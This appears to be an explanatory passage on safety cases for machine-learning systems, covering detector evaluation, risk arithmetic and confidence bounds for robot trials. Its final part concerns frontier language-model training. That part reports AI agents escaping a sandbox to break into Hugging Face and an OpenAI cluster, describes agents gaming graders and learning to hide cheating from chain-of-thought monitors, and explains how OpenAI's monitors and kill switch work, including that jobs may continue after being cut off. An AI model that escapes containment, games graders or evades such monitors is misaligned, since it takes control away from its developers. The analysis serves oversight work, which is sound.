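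The detectors performed about equally well on the usual measure, AUROC, with averages of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar step gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Haider and colleagues then replayed each run with a dangerous drop and stopped the arm earlier and earlier, until stopping prevented the drop. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before the last moment at which stopping would have worked. The results for PEDM were:

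| Change | AUROC | Dangerous drops in 100 runs | Preventable by stopping | Timely alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 75% |
| Box that moves by itself | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 29% |

The moving box had almost the same AUROC as the large box, but less than a third of the timely alarms. On average, PEDM gave timely alarms in 65 per cent of cases, the sequence predictor in 55 and the distance measure in 52. The distance measure did better than PEDM for a box near the edge, giving timely alarms in 92 per cent of cases, because the position itself was unusual.

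If the percentages apply to all the drops, as the figures suggest, PEDM raised the alarm early enough for stopping the arm to prevent about 122 of 198. Stopping could have prevented another 29, but the alarm came too late or not at all. For the remaining 47, stopping the arm would not have helped at any point. Most of these involved the moving box, which can presumably fall off the table while the arm stands still. Almost a quarter of the drops would therefore happen even with a perfect detector, and only a better fallback than stopping could prevent them.

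False-alarm rates were also high by the same scoring, averaging between 81 and 85 per cent. They count alarms in changed conditions that did not lead to a preventable drop, so they provide little evidence about nuisance alarms in ordinary conditions. They do show that unfamiliar situations are often harmless. Haider and colleagues conclude that such detectors are very sensitive but cannot distinguish dangerous unfamiliar situations from harmless ones.

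The experiment offers some qualified support for the claim that detection makes these systems safer under some changes, such as the large box, where nearly every alarm left time to stop. But the alarms that would have been early enough were identified afterwards, and the arm was not run with the detector and fallback connected.

### What work since 2024 has added

Newer research has mostly improved how detectors are measured. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Detector scores often drift upwards during a run even when nothing has changed, so a test that compares the end of a disturbed run with its beginning can count this drift as detection. To avoid this, the paper compared each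 score with the score at the same moment of an undisturbed twin run.

Under the older comparison, which lacked this precaution, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find a change in runs that had none. In an earlier test on a simulated lunar lander, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 once the twin runs removed the drift.

Ensemble disagreement reached an average AUROC of 0.864 and PEDM 0.917. The best result, 0.958, came from the researchers' own detector, on a benchmark they had also built. When set to catch 95 per cent of the disturbed steps, that detector also flagged 12.8 per cent of the undisturbed ones. At that rate, a robot that takes thousands of steps a night would raise hundreds of false alarms, and could hardly finish a room if it stopped for each one.

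Averaging a detector's score over several steps can make it more accurate, but it also delays the alarm. Averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.04 at a middle level of disturbance. The robot arm in the 2024 experiment needed an average of 10 to 20 steps of warning, depending on the change. The two experiments used different tasks, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a firm that chooses the detector with the highest AUROC may choose one that is too slow for its fallback.

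Some changes remain hard to detect. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that leading detectors failed on disturbances correlated over time. In the lunar-lander tests of *OOD-RL-Bench*, delayed observations, each of which looks normal by itself, and faults that affect only certain actions were still difficult to detect in 2026.

None of these results show how many accidents the detectors prevented. The main comparison of fifteen detectors used four kinds of disturbance. For three of the four disturbances, the researchers edited the recorded sensor data after the run, so the policy never acted on the altered data and no accident could result. Kwon and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they measured patients' results with their glucose shield in operation. That shield forecasts low glucose rather than detecting unfamiliar patients,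 which may be the better approach when a firm can predict the harm itself.

In their review, Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a level of safety. They also consider ensembles suitable for verification and for systems with lower safety demands, but insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation. A firm that relies on an ensemble alone would have to answer that objection in its safety case.

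### Calculating the remaining risk

The safety case needs the expected harm from the whole arrangement of detector, threshold and fallback. Suppose that 1 per cent of the mopping robot's missions meet unfamiliar conditions and that the detector misses 10 per cent of these. A miss causes harm 20 per cent of the time. The detector also raises false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar missions, and the fallback causes harm once in 1,000 uses, perhaps because someone trips over the stopped robot. Out of 10,000 missions, the firm can expect:

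| Kind of mission | Number | Chance of harm | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, no alarm | 10 | 20% | 2.000 |
| Unfamiliar, alarm | 90 | 0.1% | 0.090 |
| Familiar, false alarm | 495 | 0.1% | 0.495 |
| Total | 595 | | 2.585 |

The total is about 2.6 harms per 10,000 missions, compared with 20 from unfamiliar conditions if the robot had no detector. The policy can also fail in the other 9,405 missions, which are familiar and raise no alarm. If it failed once in every 10,000 such missions, the total would rise to about 3.5.

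A more sensitive detector can make the robot less safe. Suppose the firm lowers the threshold, so that misses fall to 5 per cent and false alarms rise to 20 per cent. Misses then cause only 1 harm, but the robot uses its fallback 2,075 times, which causes about 2.1 harms and raises the total to 3.1. If the fallback caused harm only once in 10,000 uses, the lower threshold would be better, with about 1.2 harms compared with 2.1 at the original threshold. The right threshold therefore depends on how often the fallback causes harm, which AUROC does not measure.

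The result depends even more on how the fallback behaves in unfamiliar conditions. The firm may have measured its figure of 1 in 1,000 on ordinary floors. If the robot slides when it tries to stop on new polish, and one in ten of those stops causes harm, the 90 correct alarms lead to 9 harms. The total is then about 11.5, although the detector is the same.

A benchmark uses its own mix of changes and often measures errors per time step rather than per mission. If a detector raises false alarms on 1 per cent of familiar steps, and the steps are independent, about 40 per cent of 50-step missions in familiar conditions will contain at least one false alarm. Keeping the rate per mission at 5 per cent would require a rate per step of about 0.1 per cent. The chance of harm after a miss must be estimated from missions in which the detector missed a change, because the changes it misses may be more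 or less dangerous than average.

Frequent false alarms can also change how staff respond. The detector in the example raises 585 alarms, of which only 90 are correct. If a member of staff has to restart the robot in person each time, about five visits in six will be for false alarms, and staff may start restarting it without checking for a problem. People who review alarms from monitors of language-model agents face the same problem.

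### Revising the case during operation

Most inputs to this calculation are estimated before release and may prove wrong in operation. Hodge and colleagues describe how alarms can trigger a revision of the model, the detector, the operating domain and the safety case. Haider and colleagues treat detection as part of continuous assurance, in which a team keeps updating the safety argument with data from use. The firm should decide beforehand which results will require a revision, because it will be tempted to dismiss unfavorable results once the robots are earning money.

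The alarm rate is the easiest figure to watch. In the example, 5.85 per cent of missions should raise an alarm. If the share of unfamiliar missions rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the alarm rate would rise only to 9.25 per cent, but the expected harm would more than quadruple, from 2.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 missions. The firm could require a review whenever a month's alarm rate exceeds 8 per cent, and restrict the robots to the least risky rooms until it has found the cause. A sharp fall in alarms also deserves a review, because a detector that has failed raises no alarms.

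Missed conditions are much harder to find because they leave no alarm in the log. In the example, a random sample of 500 missions without an alarm would contain about 0.5 missed cases on average. The firm would do better to review missions with scores just below the threshold, along with complaints, near misses and unusually long stopping distances. It can also occasionally stage unfamiliar conditions to check that the alarm still works.

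If the firm retrains the robot to handle a newly found condition, it has to repeat any tests whose results the retraining could change and recalculate the remaining risk. Until it has done so, it can exclude the condition from the operating domain, as long as the robot can recognise it.

When a system keeps learning after release, each update to its policy may take it to places where the detector has no data, which increases false alarms. Updating the detector with each night's recordings would reduce them, but it would also make the detector classify any common condition as familiar. For example, after a robot had spent ten nights on a new floor polish, the alarm might stop even though nobody had shown that the robot could brake safely there.

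Haider and colleagues recommend continuous learning from operation because no detector will recognise every unknown condition. Hodge and colleagues warn that a detector that keeps learning changes its own specification, which can widen the gap between what the system should do and what its developers specified. The firm can address both concerns by letting the robots collect data continuously but releasing updates only in fixed, tested versions. It would add recordings made on the new polish to the detector's set of familiar conditions only after braking tests had shown that the robot stops in time on that polish.

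## From test results to a supported claim: a delivery vehicle worked through

Braking tests support a safety claim only if the firm runs enough of them and measures what the claim is about. Imrie and colleagues published the objectives, test plans and results for the simulated delivery vehicle they used to demonstrate AMLAS-RL, so it is a good case for checking both points.

### The vehicle and its objectives

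The vehicle has to carry goods to a destination across an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random for each mission. It has 48 range readings, 16 each for the destination, the zones and the obstacle, and its policy sets the speeds of the left and right wheels. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step. Imrie and colleagues set three objectives:

- The vehicle reaches its destination before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
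- It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The second limit comes from a hazard study, which found that around 20 or more total steps in the zones could put the goods at substantial risk. The collision limit protects the people who would have to retrieve a damaged vehicle.

The vehicle trained for 500 episodes in Safety Gymnasium. Its reward rose as it got closer to the destination, with penalties intended for collisions and for time in unsafe zones. None of the three objectives limits collisions during this training. Simulated collisions do no harm, but Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the task with a physical robot, and they recognise that physical systems may need further training after simulation. Even at the finished vehicle's collision rate of 5.4 per cent, another 500 episodes would include about 27 collisions,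 so real-world training would need its own exploration limit.

### Four sets of results

The developers ran 1,000 trials with random starting positions. A separate verification team then ran 500 more, followed by 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. This team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour and calculated the same quantities from it.

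| | Internal trials (1,000) | General verification (500) | Starts near the obstacle (250) | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues interpreted both the general trials and the model as showing that the vehicle met its objectives, but it failed the first two near the obstacle. They concluded that it had not passed verification and advised the team to return to stage 3 and re-evaluate the training and test plans. The verification plan, which the developers could not see, exposed a weakness that 1,000 random trials had not.

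### Whether 60.8 per cent is enough

In the general trials, the vehicle reached its destination 304 times out of 500. This is 60.8 per cent, slightly above the required 60 per cent, but another 500 trials would probably give a different figure. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58 per cent would do at least this well in about one such set of trials in nine.

A confidence bound allows for this element of luck. To find the lower 95 per cent bound, an analyst looks for the true rate at which a result this good would occur only 5 per cent of the time. With several hundred trials and a rate well away from 0 and 1, a good approximation is

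p̂ − 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. For the vehicle, this gives 0.608 − 0.036, or 0.572. The test supports the claim that the vehicle succeeds at least 57.2 per cent of the time, but not the claim that it succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time. The two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent for error at each end, runs from about 56.5 to 65.1 per cent.

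The "95 per cent" describes how reliable the method is. An analyst who always calculates bounds this way will set them too high about one time in 20. The figure does not mean that this particular claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true.

At an observed success rate of 60.8 per cent, the team would need about 10,000 trials to raise the lower bound to 60 per cent. If the true rate were also 60.8 per cent, about half of tests that size would still fail to support the claim. Improving the vehicle would be a better use of effort. If its true success rate were 65 per cent, a test of about 800 trials would have a 90 per cent chance of supporting the claim.

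### An average cannot support a limit on each mission

The second objective applies to every mission, but the published results are averages. With an average of 15.51 steps in unsafe zones, every mission could have spent 15 or 16 steps there, or 369 of the 500 missions could have spent 21 steps there and the rest almost none. The average is therefore consistent with any number of breaches from 0 to 369.

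Some long stays in an unsafe zone are likely, because the vehicle ran out of energy in about a third of the internal trials. Those missions lasted 250 steps, while successful ones averaged about 89, so they left much more time for a long stay.

To calculate the average, the team must have recorded the time for each mission, so it could count the missions that exceeded 20 steps. The objective would also need to state what share of missions may do so, since no finite number of trials can show that something never happens. If the limit were 5 per cent of missions, 500 trials would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence only if at most 16 exceeded 20 steps.

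### Collisions and difficult starts

The collision objective has the best support. The vehicle collided in 27 of the 500 general trials, so the upper 95 per cent bound is about 7.4 per cent, below 10 per cent. This result applies to random starts in this simulator. The internal figure of 7.56 per cent needs an explanation, because 1,000 trials cannot produce 75.6 collisions.

The vehicle collided in 19 of the 250 trials that started near the obstacle. The observed rate of 7.6 per cent is below the limit, but its upper confidence bound of about 11 per cent is above it, so these trials do not establish that the vehicle meets the objective when it starts there.

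They do not prove that it fails the first objective there either. A success rate of 57.6 per cent in 250 trials has a 95 per cent interval of about 51.5 to 63.7 per cent, so the true rate could be above 60 per cent. This uncertainty still counts against the vehicle in a safety case, because the burden of supporting the claim is on the developer. The unsafe-zone result is clearer, because an average of 23.48 steps means that at least one mission exceeded 20.

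The objectives do not state whether the limits apply to every starting position or only to the overall mix. These results matter most if the limits apply to every position. If they apply only to the mix, and few missions start near the obstacle, good results elsewhere could hide the weakness.

### What the mathematical model added

Each state in the verification team's model consists of the remaining energy, the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and a number, m, for the vehicle's situation. The team estimated the probability of moving from each state to the next from its 5,000 trials, then used the PRISM model checker to calculate the chance of arriving and the chance of colliding.

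The model's success rate of 60.4 per cent is probably just the success rate from the trials, 3,020 in 5,000, rather than independent confirmation. If the team used the frequencies it observed and the same mix of starting positions, the expected number of moves between any two states in the model equals the number in the trials, so the share of missions that reach the destination must also be the same. Combining those trials with the 304 successes in 500 gives a lower bound of 59.4 per cent, which is still below the objective.

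A model like this is more useful for answering questions about particular situations, such as how likely a collision is when the vehicle is close to the obstacle and has little energy left. The answers depend on the model's simplifications. For example, the model does not include which way the vehicle is facing, so it treats a vehicle driving towards the obstacle the same as one driving away from it.

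The printed formulas also contain a mistake. In the model's definitions, m = 2 means that the vehicle has collided and m = 3 means that it has arrived. The formulas for the first and third objectives are

P[m = 2] ≥ 0.6 and P[m = 3] ≤ 0.1

Read literally, the formulas in the paper require the vehicle to collide in at least 60 per cent of missions and arrive in at most 10 per cent. The reported results would fail both requirements, so the team presumably ran the correct formulas and swapped the labels when writing the paper. An assessor would still need to check the formulas in the program, because a model checker can give an accurate result for the wrong formula.

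### The rule of three

A few hundred trials can support a limit of 10 per cent, but limits on rare failures need far more. If each trial has an independent chance p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs enough trials that a system at the limit would get through all of them only 5 per cent of the time:

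(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05

This gives an n of about 30,000. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3/p for any small limit p. Engineers call this the rule of three. The earlier figure of 3,000 hours for the mopping robot comes from the same rule, with a limit of one breach per 1,000 hours.

One failure raises the number of trials needed from about 30,000 to 47,000, and a second raises it to 63,000. If each physical delivery mission took five minutes, even 30,000 missions would take one vehicle 2,500 hours.

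The calculation also depends on counting every failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, point out that almost any system will eventually "pass N tests" if failures along the way do not matter. The claim has to be that the system completed N consecutive trials without a failure, and that no other failures occurred. A vehicle exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of completing such a run. If its team restarted the count after every failure, the vehicle would need 20 attempts on average, and the team could then present the last one as proof. A team that retrains the vehicle after a failure needs a new count, because the policy has changed, but its safety case should still report the earlier attempts.

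### The Quanser vehicle

*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) presents a safety case for another small vehicle, the Quanser QCar, a scale-model car for teaching and research. Other researchers had already used reinforcement learning to train the QCar to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights, in an indoor area with no more than three other cars and nothing else.

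Because the system already existed, Sivakumar applied only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS, leaving out data management, model learning and model verification. The resulting safety case contains 10 evidence documents, compared with 34 in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

One requirement is that the vehicle avoids collisions at least 96 per cent of the time. The evidence comes from four scenarios with different mixes of cautious and aggressive drivers, and the cars crossed safely in all four. If each scenario was a single run, four successes support a success rate of only about 47 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting 96 per cent at the same confidence level would take 74 runs without a collision.

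The vehicle must also perform as expected in every situation it may encounter in its operating domain. The three other cars can each drive in two styles and at five speeds, and the QCar can turn left, turn right or go straight. That makes 3,000 combinations, not counting differences in when the cars arrive.

Sivakumar also uses the results from the four scenarios to validate the requirements, but safe crossings cannot show that 96 per cent is the right limit. A vehicle that met this limit could still collide at one junction in 25, even though Sivakumar describes the hazard as a collision causing life-threatening injuries. The limit needs to be justified by an acceptable accident rate, as the stop-sign requirement was.

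Companies seldom publish their safety cases, so Sivakumar wanted to give researchers a complete example to work from. The QCar's safety case is a useful example of how to arrange an argument. Although it reports no failures and the delivery vehicle failed, it is weaker evidence of safety than the delivery vehicle's case because it reports no independent attempt to find failures.

### The problem of confirmation bias

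People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and to interpret doubtful evidence as supporting it too. Critics argue that safety cases encourage this confirmation bias, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that people can always find an argument that something is safe, whether it is or not. She considers most of the safety cases she has seen in the literature incorrect, and thinks regulators should not base certification on an argument for safety.

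According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), her criticisms echo the problems Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case, which he called "virtually worthless as a safety tool". In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research showing that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

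An unsafe vehicle could have produced the same results as the delivery vehicle. Someone looking for faults would check for this, but a developer who hopes the vehicle will pass could easily compare 60.8 with 60, and 15.51 with 20, and count two successes.

Leveson prefers regulators to require a specific process. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Leveson (2014) argues that such a process avoids the bias because developers do not choose which information to give the regulator. The delivery vehicle offers some support for this, since the planned trials near the obstacle produced unfavourable results that the team then had to report. But a team can follow a process and still misinterpret the results. Imrie and colleagues followed a detailed process with a separate verification team, yet they compared an average with a limit that applied to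 each mission.

Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, accepts in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that confirmation bias is important. He says confirmation bias is why the British and Australian systems rely on regulators to challenge safety cases rigorously. He also agrees with Leveson that it is difficult to provide evidence that something is safe, but replies that prescriptive rules have the same difficulty, because they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe.

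They also disagree about the accident record. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, stated that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this in her paper and says that published North Sea data do not support it. He agrees with her that few rigorous studies have examined whether safety cases work, partly because major accidents are rare and have many causes.

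### Recording and answering doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby note that outside reviewers, such as regulators, usually examine a safety case only periodically, and mostly towards the end of its development. They want its authors to search for defeaters from the beginning and record them in the case, much as engineers record hazards in a hazard log.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types of defeater, all of which apply to the delivery vehicle:

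- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim may be false. The average of 23.48 steps near the obstacle rebuts the claim that no mission exceeds 20.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the swapped labels in the formulas.
- An undercutting defeater identifies a gap in the reasoning. Even if the average of 15.51 steps is correct, it does not follow that every mission stayed within 20.

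Authors can respond to a defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. They may also accept a remaining doubt if they have examined it and decided that it would not change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case justified only when its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

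They also ask authors to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of its weight is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) is its probability if the claim is false. Strong evidence has a weight near 1, useless evidence has a weight of 0, and evidence against the claim has a negative weight.

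Suppose an analyst compares a vehicle 2 percentage points on the safe side of each limit with one 2 points on the unsafe side. The 304 successes in 500 trials are about 1.9 times as likely at a true success rate of 62 per cent as at 58 per cent, so the weight of this result is 0.32. The 27 collisions are more than 20,000 times as likely at a true collision rate of 8 per cent as at 12 per cent, so the weight of that result is almost exactly 1. Bloomfield and Rushby think informal ratings such as "low" and "high" are usually enough, but the numbers make the difference between the two results easy to see.

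Meeting the three objectives shows that the vehicle navigates safely only if they cover every navigation hazard. That assumption needs its own support, especially since the simulated area contains no people and only one obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby would state it as an explicit claim. Authors who cannot yet support the claim can insert a placeholder to keep the gap visible.

Doubts also accumulate across objectives. If the team had 95 per cent confidence in each of the three objectives, and its doubts about them were independent, its confidence in all three together would be 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. Such figures need caution. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence in a whole argument would give trustworthy results in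 practice. They got implausible answers from all 12 methods they examined by altering the examples originally used to present them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby have since advised using the absolute values from their own method only for comparison.

Engineers still record defeaters inconsistently. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting them, including who found the doubt, where it applies and what risk remains after the response. A shortened card for the delivery vehicle might read:

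- **Doubt:** On some missions that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle spends more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- **Source:** The verification team found this in 250 trials of the first trained policy.
- **Possible harm:** The goods may be damaged.
- **Response:** The developers retrain the vehicle with more starts near the obstacle, and the verification team runs new trials.
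- **Remaining risk:** The verification team reports the share of missions that still exceed 20 steps.
- **Next review:** The team reopens the card after any change to the policy or to where missions start.

Gohar and colleagues have tried their cards on two case studies and leave wider tests and user studies to future work, so we do not yet know whether the cards help teams find doubts they would otherwise miss. They also warn that poor documentation makes it easier to game an audit and give false confidence. A team under pressure could fill its log with doubts that are easy to answer.

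Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. They had not yet evaluated how useful this would be in practice, but it gives at least one group a reason to look for evidence against the safety case. That group needs only one strong defeater. For the delivery vehicle, it could search the records of the 500 general trials for a single mission with 21 steps in an unsafe zone.

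## Safety cases for frontier language models

The delivery vehicle could hit its obstacle hundreds of times in training without harming anyone, because the obstacle existed only in a simulator. A language model that learns to use tools, called an agent, trains on real computers. It can run code, open files and send requests over a network, so its mistakes can have real effects. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores each attempt at a task to set the agent's reward. The developer runs these attempts in a sandbox, an isolated part of its computer system.

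Safety cases for agents need the same two kinds of objectives as safety cases for robots. An exploration limit restricts what an agent may access or change during a run. A robustness objective covers the shift from the developer's tests to real use, where people give the agent longer and more varied tasks.

### What an agent may reach or change

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The technology site Diario TI (2026) reports that the agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and that OpenAI found no effect on customer data. Training runs depend on the same kind of isolation as this evaluation did.

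The strictest exploration limit, which caps the chance of ever reaching a forbidden state, is appropriate for contact with the live internet. Suppose a run contains one million attempts and the developer accepts a 1 per cent chance that any of them reaches the internet. If the attempts were independent, the chance of escape on each could be at most about 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300 million attempts without an escape to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the sandbox itself, just as the mopping robot's firm relied on a fixed override.

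Breaches are also unlikely to be independent, because every agent in the sandbox can use the same gap. If the grader checks only the final answer, an agent that gets around a restriction may score higher than one that respects it, and training then makes the breach more common.

People disagree about whether the limit should be zero. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI treats its training as a necessity and merely tries to minimise incidents. Heelan argues that a developer should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did pay, but he considers unlimited damage very different. A developer could combine the two positions by allowing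 a limited amount of repairable harm, such as unwanted requests to a public website, and keeping the total probability of a break-in at another company very small.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning of frontier models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) notes that they do not cover internal or external deployment. According to Bu Shuqing (2026), in *OpenAI Releases AI Training Safety Guidelines*, a team must document its safety argument before it starts or continues a run. The argument covers three subjects:

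- **Alignment training.** The team shows that the run is unlikely to teach the agent to misbehave. People and AI agents review the tasks, repair those in which an agent could score well by cheating, and adjust the graders to penalise such attempts.
- **Containment.** The team shows that the agent cannot leave its sandbox. Testers use saved versions of the models in training to attack the sandbox and the computers that host it, then close the gaps they find.
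- **Monitoring.** The team shows that its monitors have high recall, which means that they catch a large share of the misbehaviour that occurs, and that someone responds to priority alerts within a set time.

Automated graders should not see the agent's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. If a grader penalized reasoning that mentioned cheating, the agent could learn to cheat without mentioning it, and the monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. OpenAI also wants teams to keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions so that investigators can rely on them after an incident.

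Another member of staff then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The dissent resembles the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed, although a colleague may find it harder than an outsider to argue against a run. The argument then goes to senior reviewers, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each reviewer can veto the run.

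Several vetoes give less protection if all the reviewers read the same documents. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw. They all miss it 12.5 per cent of the time if they search independently, but every time if the flaw is visible only in data that none of them receives. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the vetoes.

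During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This is a sensible default because it prevents a dangerous run from continuing just because an engineer is asleep or undecided. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all related runs as soon as anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security gap. *OpenAI Proposes Guiding Principles for Frontier AI Training Safety* (ITHome, 2026) adds that teams should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. Such a model may have written training data for other models or graded them, so stopping its own run would not remove all of its effects.

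Mowshowitz's main addition would be to count any attempt by an agent to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stops the attempt. If one escape attempt in 100 succeeded, counting attempts would give a developer about 100 times as many events to learn from, most of them before any harm occurred.

### Which objectives have numbers

OpenAI had already published some time limits in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It added others in November. Together with the September guidelines, they give this picture:

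| Objective | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Frontier models have no live internet access during training | Zero access, with no confidence level |
| The monitoring system sends an alert after it finds concerning activity | 30 minutes |
| After a top-priority alert, staff rule out a false alarm or pause the activity | 30 minutes |
| Model output ends after an instruction to stop | 35 seconds |
| A run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert | A time limit, but reports give no figure |
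| Monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour | "High recall", but reports give no figure |
| Models that recognise tests too often do not proceed | Blocking thresholds, but reports give no figures |
| Harm during a run stays acceptably unlikely | None reported |

Nearly all the figures measure how fast OpenAI reacts after its monitors detect something. An assessor also needs to know how often the monitors miss something. If they caught only half of all escapes, OpenAI could meet every time limit in the table and still leave the other half running.

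The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as treating safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. OpenAI does not claim that the documents already match those of older industries. This unpredictability is a fair reason for having no credible estimate of the probability of catastrophe yet, but a weaker reason for leaving out a target for recall, which a team can measure by staging known kinds of misbehaviour and counting how many its monitors catch.

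### What OpenAI had in practice by November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it is released to the public. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

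How much OpenAI relies on each safeguard changes between stages. In research, it relies heavily on the sandbox and on monitoring because it is less sure that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. According to ITHome's *OpenAI Discloses a Loss-of-Control Scare* (2026), a model in internal use can reach much more of the internet, as well as staff messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring. The safety case for internal use therefore cannot simply reuse the case for training, because the sandbox, the strongest safeguard in the first stage, is weaker in the next.

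The company has also built a central stopping system called Control Room. As Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes it, every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The system then works in four steps:

1. A job gets its own identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
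3. A person or a monitor that wants to stop the job sends its number to Control Room.
4. Control Room refuses the job's later requests, and output ends within 35 seconds.

If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI Has Introduced Control Room* (2026) reports that this rule already applied to research on frontier models and would soon apply to other research. A team can test Control Room, like the mopping robot's fixed override, without knowing what the agent has learned.

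However, Control Room supports only a narrow claim. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* (2026) points out that the research job may keep running after it loses access to the model. So a program that an agent has already started could continue unless another safeguard stops it. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system under different operating conditions, or counts of how often the system has stopped jobs or responded to false alarms.

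Requiring an approved safety case for each job is a clear advance on September, when OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration. The requirement ensures only that somebody has approved each safety case, and an assessor would have to read the case to judge whether it deserved approval.

### The 30-minute alert

Two results can be compared with OpenAI's alert target. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that the company replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the live internet. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began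 reviewing it three minutes later.

OpenAI's target measures the time from when the monitoring system finds concerning activity to when it sends an alert, but the reported times start at the escape. If the monitors took ten hours to find an escape and sent the alert five minutes later, OpenAI would still meet its target. The reported times are more useful for a safety case because they also include the time taken to find the escape.

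Even so, two cases show very little about how reliably the monitors work. If both counted as independent successes, the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on the success rate would be √0.05, or about 22 per cent. Supporting a rate of at least 95 per cent at the same confidence level would take 59 successes without a failure.

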